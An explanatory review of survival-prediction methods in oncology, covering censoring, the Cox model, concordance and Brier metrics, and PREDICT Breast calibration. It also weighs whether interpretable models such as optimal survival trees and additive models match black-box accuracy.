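# Interpretable and Black-Box Survival Models in Oncology: Does Transparency Cost Accuracy?

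## Background: survival models, and how their accuracy and transparency are judged

A survival model predicts how long it will be until an event happens to a person. In oncology the event is usually death or the return of a cancer after treatment, and clinicians use these models to estimate a patient's prognosis, meaning how long the patient is likely to live or stay free of disease. The most common one, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, is a short formula that a clinician can read term by term. Newer models average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees or pass the patient's data through a neural network, and nobody can follow their calculations in the same way. Statisticians, computer scientists and clinicians disagree about whether medicine loses accuracy by keeping to models that people can read.

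Treatment decisions depend on these predictions. After surgery for early breast cancer, for example, some women receive chemotherapy to kill cancer cells that may have spread undetected. Chemotherapy lowers the risk of dying from breast cancer, but the benefit is small for a woman whose risk is already low, and the harms include a higher risk of death from other causes. PREDICT Breast, a web tool that went online in Britain in 2011, estimates the benefit for each patient. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) describes how the Cambridge Breast Unit uses such estimates. Doctors there usually advise against chemotherapy if it would lower a woman's ten-year risk of dying from breast cancer by less than 3 percentage points, and usually advise it if the reduction would be more than 5 points. Between those thresholds, the decision depends more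 on the patient's preference. An error of two or three points in the estimate can therefore change the advice.

### Censoring, survival and hazard

Survival data rule out ordinary regression because for many patients the event has not happened yet. A patient may still be alive when the study closes, lose touch with the hospital, or have another event that makes further follow-up impossible, as Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers. The researcher then knows only a lower limit on the survival time. Statisticians call this censoring, and it is common. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 23-year study of prostate cancer in which roughly 68 to 80 percent of the men did not die of the disease, so their times to that event were censored.

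Standard methods assume that censoring carries no information about prognosis. That is reasonable for a patient who moves to another city, but not for patients who leave a drug trial because the drug is making them ill. Their outlook is probably worse than that of the patients who stay, and no routine calculation corrects the resulting bias.

Two functions describe the data. The survival function S(t) is the probability of still being free of the event at time t after the starting point, which is often the diagnosis. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t among those who have not yet had it. Either one determines the other:

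S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

A constant hazard of 0.1 per year, for instance, leaves exp(−0.5), or 61 percent, of patients alive after five years. Real hazards change over time. In Clark and colleagues' example of 825 women with ovarian cancer in Edinburgh, the hazard was high in the first year after diagnosis and then fell, and five-year survival was 29 percent.

The Kaplan–Meier curve is the usual way to estimate S(t) from censored data. An example with five invented patients shows how it works and is used again below. The last column gives each patient's risk score from a model, with higher scores predicting earlier death.

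| Patient | Last follow-up (months) | Status at that time | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | died | 5 |
| B | 12 | died | 2 |
| C | 18 | alive | 3 |
| D | 24 | died | 4 |
| E | 36 | alive | 1 |

The curve starts at 1 and drops only when a patient dies. At 6 months, one of the five patients at risk dies, so the curve falls to 4/5, or 0.8. At 12 months, one of the remaining four dies, and the curve falls to 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. Patient C leaves at 18 months, which doesn't change the curve, but only two patients are then at risk at 24 months, when D dies and the curve falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. Estimated two-year survival is therefore 30 percent. Counting C as a two-year survivor would have given 40 percent, and excluding C would have given 25 percent. The method instead counts C as at risk for only the 18 months C was under observation.

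### The Cox model

A Kaplan–Meier curve describes a group. To predict for an individual, a model has to connect the hazard with what the doctor has measured: age, tumour size, the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer. Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part II*, give the Cox model's version of that connection, which in compact notation is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(b·x)

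Here x is the list of the patient's features, b is a list of weights estimated from the data, and b·x is the weighted sum b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard of a patient whose features all equal zero. It can take any shape over time, so the analyst need not guess whether deaths come early or late, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

The exponential of a single weight is a hazard ratio. For example, Grootes and colleagues fitted the current PREDICT model, version 3.0, to data from 35,474 women from the east of England. For tumours with oestrogen receptors ("ER-positive" tumours), the model's weight on tumour grade, a score from 1 to 3 for how abnormal the cells look, is 0.705, which gives a hazard ratio of exp(0.705), or about 2.02. This means that if two women with ER-positive disease are alike in everything else in the model, the one whose tumour is a grade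 higher dies of breast cancer at about twice the rate at any given moment, provided both are still alive.

A Cox model predicts survival as S₀(t) raised to the power exp(b·x), where S₀ is the baseline survival, so doubling the rate does not halve the chance of survival. If 90 percent of women with the lower-grade tumour avoid death from breast cancer for ten years, the predicted share for women with the higher-grade tumour is 0.90 to the power 2.02, or about 81 percent.

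The first of the Cox model's two main assumptions is proportional hazards. The ratio between two patients' hazards must be the same in the third month as in the twelfth year, so their hazard curves can never cross. Some treatments plausibly violate this assumption by helping at first and harming later. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, simulated 3,000 patients on such a treatment and fitted two models to the data. The Cox model missed the reversal, but a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the patients and features, detected it. Because they built the reversal into the data, the simulation shows that the Cox model can miss such an effect, but not how often this matters in a clinic.

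The second assumption is linearity. In the plain model, each extra centimetre of tumour adds the same amount to b·x, and the effect of each feature doesn't depend on the others. An analyst can relax both restrictions by hand. Grootes and colleagues fitted separate models for ER-positive and ER-negative disease, and found that a step in grade multiplies the hazard by only about 1.4 in the ER-negative group. They also replaced the straight lines for age and tumour size with curves. For size in ER-positive disease, the best-fitting curve peaked at 7.4 centimetres and then fell, as if the very largest tumours were less dangerous. Only 414 tumours in that group were larger than 7.5 centimetres, with 80 deaths among them, and the researchers judged a real decline unlikely, so they used a curve that flattens off instead. They could make this correction because they could see the suspect term in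 the model. The correction may still be wrong, and they concede that a biological explanation for the decline is conceivable.

### Ranking patients: the concordance index

Researchers usually summarise a survival model's accuracy with the concordance index, or C-index, which measures discrimination, meaning how well the model ranks patients by risk. A pair of patients is comparable if the shorter follow-up time ended in the event, because only then is it certain who had the event first. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient who had the event first also has the higher risk score, with tied scores usually counting as half. Random guessing gives a C-index of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

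Of the five patients in the example, A died first, so A forms a comparable pair with each of the other four. B died at 12 months, when C, D and E were all still alive, which adds three pairs. D's death at 24 months adds the pair with E, for a total of eight. C and D are not comparable because C's follow-up ended at 18 months, so it is unknown whether C outlived D. C and E are not comparable either, because both were alive when last seen. The model correctly orders all four of A's pairs and the pair of D and E. It gives B a score of 2, which is correctly above E's score but incorrectly below those of C and D, who both outlived B. Six of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, and the C-index is 6/8 = 0.75.

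This calculation uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying all five by a hundred still gives a C-index of 0.75. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) prove in *Value-Monotonicity Matters* that, in general, any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the C-index unchanged.

Three versions are in common use.

- Harrell's, the one just computed, counts every comparable pair equally.
- Uno's gives more weight to pairs whose earlier event came at a time when censoring had already removed many patients, and ignores events after a chosen cut-off, so that the result depends less on how long a particular study happened to follow people.
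- Antolini's compares the two patients' predicted survival probabilities at the moment of the earlier event, where the other two need a single fixed score per patient.

On the five patients, Uno's version with a cut-off at 36 months gives 0.78, because the correctly ordered pair of D and E now counts 2.25 times. Antolini's version agrees with Harrell's for any Cox model, because a Cox model's survival curves cannot cross. For models whose curves do cross, the choice of version can change which model scores highest. In *The C-index Multiverse*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025) fitted five models to the records of 1,937 breast cancer patients. By Uno's index with a ten-year cut-off, the Cox model scored 0.635 and DeepHit, a neural network, came last with 0.591. By Antolini's, DeepHit came first with 0.660 and the Cox model last with 0.632, probably because DeepHit is trained to produce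 the kind of ordering that Antolini's index counts. A comparison between a readable model and a black box therefore means little unless both scores come from the same version of the index. They should preferably come from the same software too, since Sierra and colleagues also found that programs that compute an index of the same name can treat ties and censoring differently.

### Getting the probabilities right: the Brier score and calibration

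A patient deciding about chemotherapy needs a probability, and a model can rank patients well even when its probabilities are badly off. The Brier score measures the error in those probabilities. It is the average, across patients, of the squared difference between the predicted chance of being event-free at a chosen time and the actual outcome, counted as 1 if the patient was event-free and 0 if not. A prediction of 90 percent contributes 0.01 if the patient is event-free at that time and 0.81 if not. A model that predicts 50 percent for everyone scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

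The Brier score also needs a correction for censoring. Nobody knows whether patient C is alive at 24 months, so C contributes no error term. The correction gives C's weight to D and E, the two patients still under observation when C left, so each of them counts one and a half times and the total weight is still five. The integrated Brier score averages the corrected score over the whole follow-up period, and lower is better. Under random censoring it is a proper scoring rule, which means that on average no set of predictions can beat the true probabilities. The usual forms of the C-index lack that guarantee. However, the integrated Brier score is hard to interpret. Lillelund and colleagues ranked seven measures by how easily a person can interpret them, and placed it sixth and Harrell's C-index second.

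Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed event frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 percent of the patients given a 20 percent risk have the event. Researchers usually check this by sorting patients into groups by predicted risk and comparing the average prediction in each group with the observed frequency.

Between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of PREDICT, calibration improved substantially while discrimination barely changed. Version 2.2 was based on women diagnosed around 2000, and treatment has improved since. Among 27,674 women with ER-positive disease in the West Midlands, version 2.2 predicted 2,040 deaths from breast cancer within ten years and version 3.0 predicted 1,600; the actual number was 1,509. Grootes and colleagues found that the area under the curve (AUC), a measure related to the C-index but for a fixed time horizon, rose only from 0.793 to 0.804. Of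 the 10,053 West Midlands patients whom version 2.2 put at medium or high risk, and who would therefore have been candidates for chemotherapy, version 3.0 moved 3,821 (38 percent) to low risk.

Tests in other countries support the distinction, though the gain in calibration is uneven. *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool* covers 5,424 patients at a hospital in Wenzhou, China. The AUC for five-year survival was slightly lower with the new version (0.756 against 0.771), but the gap between predicted and observed survival shrank from 7.3 percentage points to 2.0. Among Swedish patients aged 40 or under, *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* reports that the average error in ten-year mortality fell from 9.75 points to 5.10, which is still large. A Dutch study, *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, found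 that the two versions had errors of similar size in the population as a whole. One underestimated ten-year survival by 1.6 points and the other overestimated it by 1.9. Both generations of PREDICT are Cox models that anyone can read, so a readable model can still go out of date.

Most published evidence concerns how well models rank patients by risk. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on survival prediction from 2023 to 2025 and found that 62 reported Harrell's C-index, which measures this ranking. Only 26 reported a Brier score corrected for censoring, and 9 reported D-calibration, a test of the predicted survival curves as a whole.

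### Readable, explained and published

"Transparent" is a loose word, and people use it for three properties that have little to do with one another.

An interpretable model's own structure shows how it arrives at each prediction. PREDICT is interpretable because a doctor with a calculator could reproduce its answer by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A small decision tree that splits patients by lymph nodes, then by grade, and assigns each patient to one of six survival curves is also interpretable.

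A black-box model can also be explained after training by a second procedure, which describes what drove a prediction and leaves the model unchanged. One such procedure changes a single feature of one patient, such as age, while holding the others fixed, and plots how the predicted survival curve responds. The plot can be informative, but it does not show how the model calculates the curve. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes such explanations from interpretable models and argues that they are likely to prolong bad practice where the stakes are high. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more accepting of them and points out that human experts can also give reasons for their decisions, although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.

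Publishing a model does not make it easier to understand. Sierra and colleagues put their code online, including DeepHit, so anyone can rerun the network, but it is still hard to read. Conversely, a company may sell a risk score that is a simple sum of points but keep the points secret. Rudin uses "black box" for both functions too complicated for a person to comprehend and functions whose owners keep them secret, but disclosure solves only the problem of secrecy.

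Even within the first category, the boundary is not sharp. Lipton separates several tests: whether a person could take in the whole model and work through a prediction in reasonable time, whether each part, such as a single weight, has a meaning of its own, and whether the training procedure comes with guarantees, such as always reaching the same solution. A Cox model with six clinical features does well on all of them. If the same model is given the activity of 5,000 genes, it fails the first test, because nobody can hold 5,000 weights in mind or do the sum. The second test becomes doubtful too, since the weight on one gene depends on which others are in the model. Lipton illustrates that problem with a linear model of flu risk, in which vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age. Lipton concludes that a linear model with very many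 features, or a very deep tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin, who argues the opposite side, also describes a spectrum and denies that a single definition could serve every field. Ten years after Lipton's paper, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts its models by the same tests.

The Cox model is also somewhat harder to interpret than its reputation suggests. Langbein and colleagues note that critics have questioned whether hazard ratios are easy to interpret even when all the model's assumptions hold. The arithmetic above suggests one reason, which is that a doctor can read the model and still mistake "twice the hazard" for "twice as likely to be dead in ten years."

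If people can read a model, they have a chance to notice when it has learned a misleading pattern. Lipton retells a well-known case from outside oncology, in which a model for pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The data supported this prediction because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If hospitals had then used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost that treatment. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed its prediction without revealing this danger.

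### The question

Rudin has proposed that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, no one should use a black box unless they can prove that no interpretable model comes close to it in accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would nearly end the use of black boxes for such decisions. That prediction holds only if interpretable models of comparable accuracy nearly always exist. Whether they do in cancer prognosis has to be tested by measuring how much accuracy is lost, if any, when only interpretable models are allowed and data and effort are equal.

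The accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model is the accuracy of the best model of any kind minus that of the best interpretable one, measured on patients whose data were not used to fit either model. This difference could not be negative with unlimited data, because models of any kind include the interpretable ones. It can be negative when there are only a few hundred patients, because a flexible model may fit noise in its training data and then predict less accurately for new patients than a simple formula does.

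"Equal data" means the same patients and the same measurements. If a network that reads tissue slides beats a Cox model restricted to age and stage, the result shows that the slides are useful, not that the network is the better model. "Equal effort" is harder to arrange, because most methods have settings to tune and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024), whose *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data* promotes no method of its own, normally allow 50 rounds of search per setting, so a Cox variant with one setting gets 50 rounds and a type of forest with six gets 300. They tune on one part of the data and test on another, in rotation, and run the whole procedure twice, tuning first for Harrell's C-index and then for the integrated Brier score.

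Such a budget equalises computation but not the analyst's work. Developing the curves for age and tumour size in PREDICT, and deciding to overrule one of them, required knowledge of the disease. A benchmark that compares a plain linear Cox model with a well-tuned forest may therefore understate how well readable models can perform.

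## The view that interpretable models give up no accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case that people can insist on interpretable models without losing accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as a patient's age or the number of lymph nodes with cancer. Once an analyst has prepared such a table sensibly, deep networks, random forests and boosted trees (long sequences of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before) often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of if-then rules. Deep learning has brought large gains on images, and there Rudin argues only that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

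### Why not keep the black box and explain it?

A hospital could also keep a complex model and attach a post-hoc explanation to it. Rudin argues against this in much of her article. If an explanation reproduced the black box's calculation in every case, it would be a readable model with the same accuracy, and the hospital would not need the black box. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that matches the black box for 90 percent of patients misdescribes it for the other 10 percent, and the doctor does not know which patients those are.

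An explanation may match nearly all of a model's predictions and still describe a different calculation from the model's. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so the approximation could use race as a stand-in for them even if COMPAS does not use race. An explanation of a cancer model could go wrong in the same way. Large tumours have often spread to more lymph nodes, so an approximation can use tumour size where the model uses the number of affected nodes, or the reverse.

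This reasoning is strongest against explanations that imitate the black box. Rudin would call a plot of predicted survival against age a summary of predictions, and thinks the word "explanation" is misleading. Such summaries can leave out nearly everything that matters. In one of the article's examples, a map of which parts of an image a network uses is almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

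Rudin also raises two practical problems with opaque scores. The first is that users may not know what a score leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but they may not know the score omits it. Similarly, an oncologist would not know whether to adjust for a patient's heart disease if nobody could tell whether the score already included it. The second problem is that complicated scores are prone to clerical error. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if staff mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

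The article's claims about accuracy rest more on experience than on systematic comparison. A model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data, while reading the models and then repairing the data improved the predictions significantly. Rudin concludes that interpretability can lead to better accuracy. The PREDICT researchers hoped for a similar gain when they overrode the falling curve for very large breast tumours. Neither the grid project nor PREDICT shows that finding the fault required a readable model, and Rudin's main examples do not involve censored survival times. Rudin has not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but allows that one may exist.

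### Why many good models should include a simple one

Rudin has since offered a theoretical reason for the pattern. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that for many datasets, quite different models achieve about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect. Breiman also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that these two beliefs conflict, because where there are many good models, some are likely to be simple.

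The argument begins with noise in survival times, since two women of the same age with the same tumour measurements may survive for very different times. This noise makes a model's error vary from sample to sample, so a flexible model that fits one group of patients closely does worse on the next. The analyst sees the poor test results and moves to a smaller, less flexible family of models, in which a larger share of the candidates perform about equally well.

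The other half of the argument is about distances between functions, where similar functions lie close together. If the set of good models is large enough to contain a ball of complex models, and simple functions can approximate complex ones, then the ball also contains a simple function.

Whether a straight-line risk score is among the good models depends on how curved the best score is and how noisy the data are. Let x be a feature scaled to run from −1 to 1, and suppose the best possible risk score is x + 0.1x². The closest straight line is x + 0.03, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.03. If the data are so noisy that every score within 0.1 of the best one predicts about equally well, the straight line is among the good models. If the best score is x + x² instead, the closest line has a typical error of 0.30, which is outside that tolerance. More noise would widen the tolerance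 and might bring the line within it.

Rudin states that a simple model is likely to be among the good models when outcomes are noisy and simple functions come close to complex ones. Clinical tables in oncology are noisy, judging by the models that Sierra and colleagues fitted to breast cancer records, none of which came close to ranking patients perfectly. Whether simple functions come close enough depends on what counts as simple. Rudin means additive models, which give each feature its own curve, and carefully optimised trees, all small enough to fit on a sheet of paper. Rudin does not defend plain linear models, and knows of no healthcare model in which risk should be linear in age. A forest that beats a plain Cox model therefore does not refute Rudin's view.

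The argument is most likely to fail for images. Rudin argues that neural networks dominate computer vision because its problems have no noise: a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Prognosis from a tissue slide is different because the patient's survival is still uncertain. But the input is a huge number of pixels, and it is hard to think of a simple function of pixels that would come close to a good network. Without such a function, noise in the outcome does not imply that an interpretable model can match the network's accuracy.

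The number of patients should matter too. As it grows, chance differences between samples shrink, so there is less reason to prefer simpler models. Complex models might therefore improve accuracy in a registry of millions but not in a trial of 700 patients. However, in *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026), which covers 3.5 million Swedes, Cox models reached AUCs similar to those of a neural network.

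Even when an accurate simple model exists, researchers may fail to find it. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. His tree-growing method, CART, from 1984, picks each split by a rule of thumb. Rudin replies that his grades applied to CART, since a better tree may have existed that CART could not find. Searching thoroughly for the best tree is a hard computational problem that the computers of 1984 could not handle.

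If many models are equally accurate, people can choose among them on other grounds. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) suggests searching them for the fairest one, and proposes interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions. But "equally accurate" means equal to within some tolerance, and the theory does not settle how large a loss of accuracy a cancer patient should accept.

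### The asthma case

The pneumonia model that Lipton described, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, comes from work by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues. The version they published in 2015 was additive, so a doctor could see that the asthma term lowered the predicted risk when it should have raised it. The doctor could then ask why and correct that term without changing the rest of the model.

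When the asthma problem first came up in the 1990s, researchers gave up some accuracy for a model they could read. Their most accurate model was a neural network, but they chose a less accurate logistic regression. A simpler system trained on the same data had revealed the asthma pattern, and they could not tell what else of that kind the network had learned. The additive model was a later attempt to recover the lost accuracy. The case therefore doesn't show that readable models give up no accuracy, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

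Hospital records contain many misleading predictors like this. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) mentions that a visit from a priest can be highly correlated with death. A black-box model could rely heavily on these visits without anyone noticing, then fail in a hospital that doesn't record them.

### Survival trees with a guarantee

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Sparse Survival Trees*, built the thorough search that CART lacked, for survival data. Rudin is one of the four authors. In a survival tree, yes-or-no questions lead each patient to an end point, or leaf, and the prediction is the Kaplan–Meier curve of the training patients there. Older programs choose the top question first, fix it and work downwards, so an early mistake stays in the tree. The new program looks for the tree t that minimises

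R(t) = L(t) + λH(t)

where L(t) is the integrated Brier score on the training data, H(t) is the number of leaves, and λ is a penalty that the analyst chooses. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to lower the integrated Brier score by more than 0.01 to earn its place. The analyst can also cap the depth of the tree.

There are too many possible trees to try them all, so the program discards whole groups that cannot contain the best one. It can do this because the loss is a sum over patients, so once the program has settled some leaves of a partly built tree, every tree grown from it has at least the loss from those leaves. Suppose that the penalty per leaf, λ, is 0.01, that the best complete tree so far has a total of 0.180, and that a partly built tree has five leaves, of which the settled ones contribute 0.135 to the loss. Its total is at least 0.135 + 0.05 = 0.185, so the program drops it and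 every tree that could grow from it. If the settled leaves contributed only 0.125, the total could be as low as 0.175, and the program would keep the tree itself as a candidate. But any further split would add at least one leaf and raise the minimum to 0.185, so the program could still ignore all of the tree's descendants.

Other bounds also narrow the search. Patients with identical features always land in the same leaf, so if their outcomes differ, every tree must make some error on them. The program can also use the errors of a reference model, such as a random survival forest, as a guess at the least error any tree could make. In four trials this cut training time by 40 to 95 percent. If the guess is too high, the program may miss the best tree, but Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the result can be. Here a black box helps find the model meant to replace it, and Rudin's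 2018 article accepts black boxes as tools of investigation, for example to learn what accuracy is achievable.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with three programs that grow trees from the top down, using 11 real survival datasets and six adapted from other prediction tasks. They scored each tree by the proportion by which it reduced the integrated Brier score of a single Kaplan–Meier curve for everyone, so 0 means the features did not help and 1 means perfect prediction. On a well-known dataset of veterans with lung cancer, the optimal tree scored 0.328 with eight leaves, and a tree from one of the older programs scored 0.280 with ten. The trees are optimal only for the data the program searched, but they also tended to do better in cross-validation, where each tree predicts for cases left out of its training.

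Beating other trees is weak evidence that a tree can match a black box. The evidence on black boxes comes from two smaller experiments on five datasets, none of them about health. The scores on held-out data, compared with those of a Cox model, were as follows.

| Dataset | Optimal tree | Cox model |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 0.470 | 0.495 |
| Credit | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| Employee | 0.634 | 0.376 |
| Maintenance | 0.983 | 0.898 |
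| Servo | 0.360 | 0.487 |

On the churn data, which concern customers leaving a company, a boosted Cox model scored 0.561, the tree 0.470 and a random survival forest 0.398. Zhang and colleagues describe their tree as generally better than the forest and close to the boosted model, but the boosted model's lead of 0.09 here is not small. Their list of limitations gives a better summary, that it is "not clear" whether sparse survival methods match black boxes. The forest's score may also understate what forests can do, since a forest averages many trees to improve on single ones, and this one did worse than a single tree.

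### One curve per feature

A tree with eight leaves has only eight survival curves to give out, so a woman of 41 and a woman of 69 may well receive the same one. An additive model keeps gradual differences. It has the form

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where each fⱼ is a curve for a single feature. If every curve is a straight line and the sum is the logarithm of the hazard ratio, this is the Cox model. Grootes and colleagues chose the curves for age and tumour size in PREDICT by hand. Newer methods learn all the curves from the data, often with one small neural network per feature. Nobody can follow the arithmetic inside those networks, but this hardly matters, because a function of one number can be drawn in full on one plot.

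DNAMite belongs to this group. It predicts the probability that the event has happened by each of several chosen times, rather than a hazard. Each feature's network produces one number per time, and the model adds these up across features and converts the totals into probabilities. A feature can therefore matter in the first year and not in the fifth, which a standard Cox model does not allow. *Interpretable Prediction and Feature Selection for Survival Analysis* (Van Ness and Udell, 2024), which presents an earlier model called DyS, gives an example of why this is useful. A child with cancer is at much higher risk of dying soon than a typical 60-year-old, but may be at lower risk later if the child survives to adulthood.

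DNAMite is also designed to capture sudden jumps, which neural networks tend to miss because they draw curves that are too smooth. It cuts each feature into bins, learns a separate set of numbers for each bin, and blends each bin with its neighbours. One setting controls how far the blending reaches. Missing values get their own bin. To improve calibration, Van Ness and colleagues train DNAMite on an error measure much like the censoring-corrected Brier score. They want good calibration from the start because correcting it later would distort the scale on which people read the curves.

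The height of a curve is in log-odds, not percentage points, because the model turns a sum into a probability at the end. A doctor therefore can't read the height as the same percentage-point change in risk for every patient. For example, a feature that adds 1 to the sum raises a 12 percent risk to 27 percent, but a 50 percent risk to 73 percent.

Van Ness and colleagues tested DNAMite on synthetic data whose true curves they knew, and it estimated those curves more accurately than earlier additive models did. On real data, they report that it discriminated about as well as the leading interpretable and black-box models and was better calibrated.

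Correlated features cause another problem for additive models. If tumour size and node count rise together, the model can shift risk from one curve to the other while its predictions barely change, and a plot of either curve may then mislead. Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ADHAM*, respond by learning a separate hazard for each feature and then taking a weighted average:

h(t | x) = w₁(x) h₁(t | x₁) + … + wₚ(x) hₚ(t | xₚ)

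The weights add up to 1 and depend on which of several subgroups the patient resembles. Each subgroup has its own list of important features. For one seriously ill hospital patient, the model attributed the short-term risk to a high white blood cell count and the long-term risk to advanced cancer, a distinction that a single hazard ratio cannot show.

ADHAM also uses the subgroups to let features interact, since all of a patient's features help set the weight on each one. A neural network assigns patients to subgroups using every feature, so a reader can see which subgroup a patient resembles but not exactly why. Because ADHAM averages the single-feature hazards, the combined hazard can never exceed the highest of them. In a Cox model, by contrast, two features that each double the hazard together multiply it by four. Ketenci and colleagues report that ADHAM predicts about as well as the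 leading survival models, including the additive ones.

### From a network to a formula

CoxKAN, which Knottenbelt and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to produce a formula instead of a set of plots. It keeps the Cox model's baseline hazard and replaces the weighted sum b·x with the output of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. Each connection in this network applies an adjustable curve to its input, and the units only add the results. In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies its input by a number, and each unit applies a fixed function to the total.

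To reduce the model to a formula, the software first removes unnecessary curves, which a penalty pushes towards zero during training. It then compares each remaining curve with a library of familiar functions, such as a straight line, a square, a logarithm or an exponential, which it can stretch and shift to fit. It replaces each curve with the best match. The resulting functions combine into one expression for the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which a person can write down and check.

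If the network has more than one layer, such a formula can include interactions between features even though the units only add. For example, (x + y)² − x² − y² equals 2xy, a product of two features. Replacing a learned curve with a familiar function can reduce accuracy, because the two seldom match exactly. Researchers therefore have to test the final formula, rather than the network it came from, against a black box. Even a short formula can be hard to read. Few doctors could say what the logarithm of a sum of squares of five features implies for a patient whose tumour is a centimetre larger.

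*Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) searches the space of formulas directly, without a neural network. It justifies this approach by arguing that existing flexible but readable survival models, including survival trees, have had several limitations in practice. If that is right, it counts against the other methods described here.

### Using a forest to improve a Cox model

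A black box can also help design an ordinary Cox model. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models*, published in November, trained a random survival forest, explained its predictions with SHAP, and used the explanation to redesign a Cox model. The Cox model, not the forest, then makes the predictions for patients. SHAP divides each of the forest's predictions among the features, giving each feature a positive or negative credit for every patient.

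The preprint from May, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, describes how credits become recommendations. The analyst drops a feature if its average credit is negligible, and adds a curved term if the credit has almost no straight-line relationship with the feature's value. If the credits of one feature differ between groups defined by another, such as people under and over 65, the analyst adds an interaction between the two features. The test for curves is crude because it catches a U-shape but would miss a risk that climbs and then levels off, which still has a strong straight-line relationship with the feature.

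The main dataset covers falls rather than cancer. Among 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or over, 8,489 had a fall or related injury within a year. The redesigned Cox model had a C-index of 0.719, against 0.715 for the plain one. The difference of 0.004 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.007, so it is probably real but small. When the researchers began with all 409 available features instead of 59 chosen ones, the redesign raised the C-index from 0.713 to 0.722. It did so mostly by simplifying the model, removing 304 features and cutting the number of parameters from 423 to 129. The calibration slope, which is 1 for an ideal model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme, also improved from 0.846 to 0.952.

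The results in the version that Yan and colleagues submitted to the journal in June looked more impressive. With a somewhat different group of patients and definition of the outcome, redesigning the Cox model raised its C-index from 0.805 to 0.815. The forest scored 0.820 on those data, so the redesigned model recovered two thirds of the forest's lead. But it used 221 interactions, more than any doctor could keep track of. The published model has four, each between age and another variable.

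For breast cancer, the preprint reports results on 686 women from a German trial, using eight features. The plain Cox model had a C-index of 0.665, the forest 0.673 and the redesigned Cox model 0.687. At face value, a readable model beat the black box that guided its design, which can happen in a small dataset. However, these scores come from one random split that left about 137 women for testing. The C-index for falls was uncertain by 0.007 in either direction even with a test set of roughly 49,000 people, so the uncertainty with 137 women must be many times larger, and larger than the differences between the three models. The preprint gives zero-width intervals for the breast cancer scores, which cannot be right. The redesigned model also includes 14 of the 28 possible interactions between the eight features, which makes it much harder to read than the plain Cox model.

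### Objections

Interpretable models differ widely in accuracy. On the employee data, the optimal tree scored 0.634 and the Cox model 0.376. On the servo data, the Cox model was ahead by 0.13. Both models are readable, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between the tree and the boosted black box on the churn data. So even if some readable model matches the best black box on a given dataset, a clinic that always uses the same type of readable model may lose a good deal of accuracy. Rudin's advice to try several types is reasonable, but analysts then have to choose between them without looking at the test data, because the best of six scores on a small test set will be inflated by chance.

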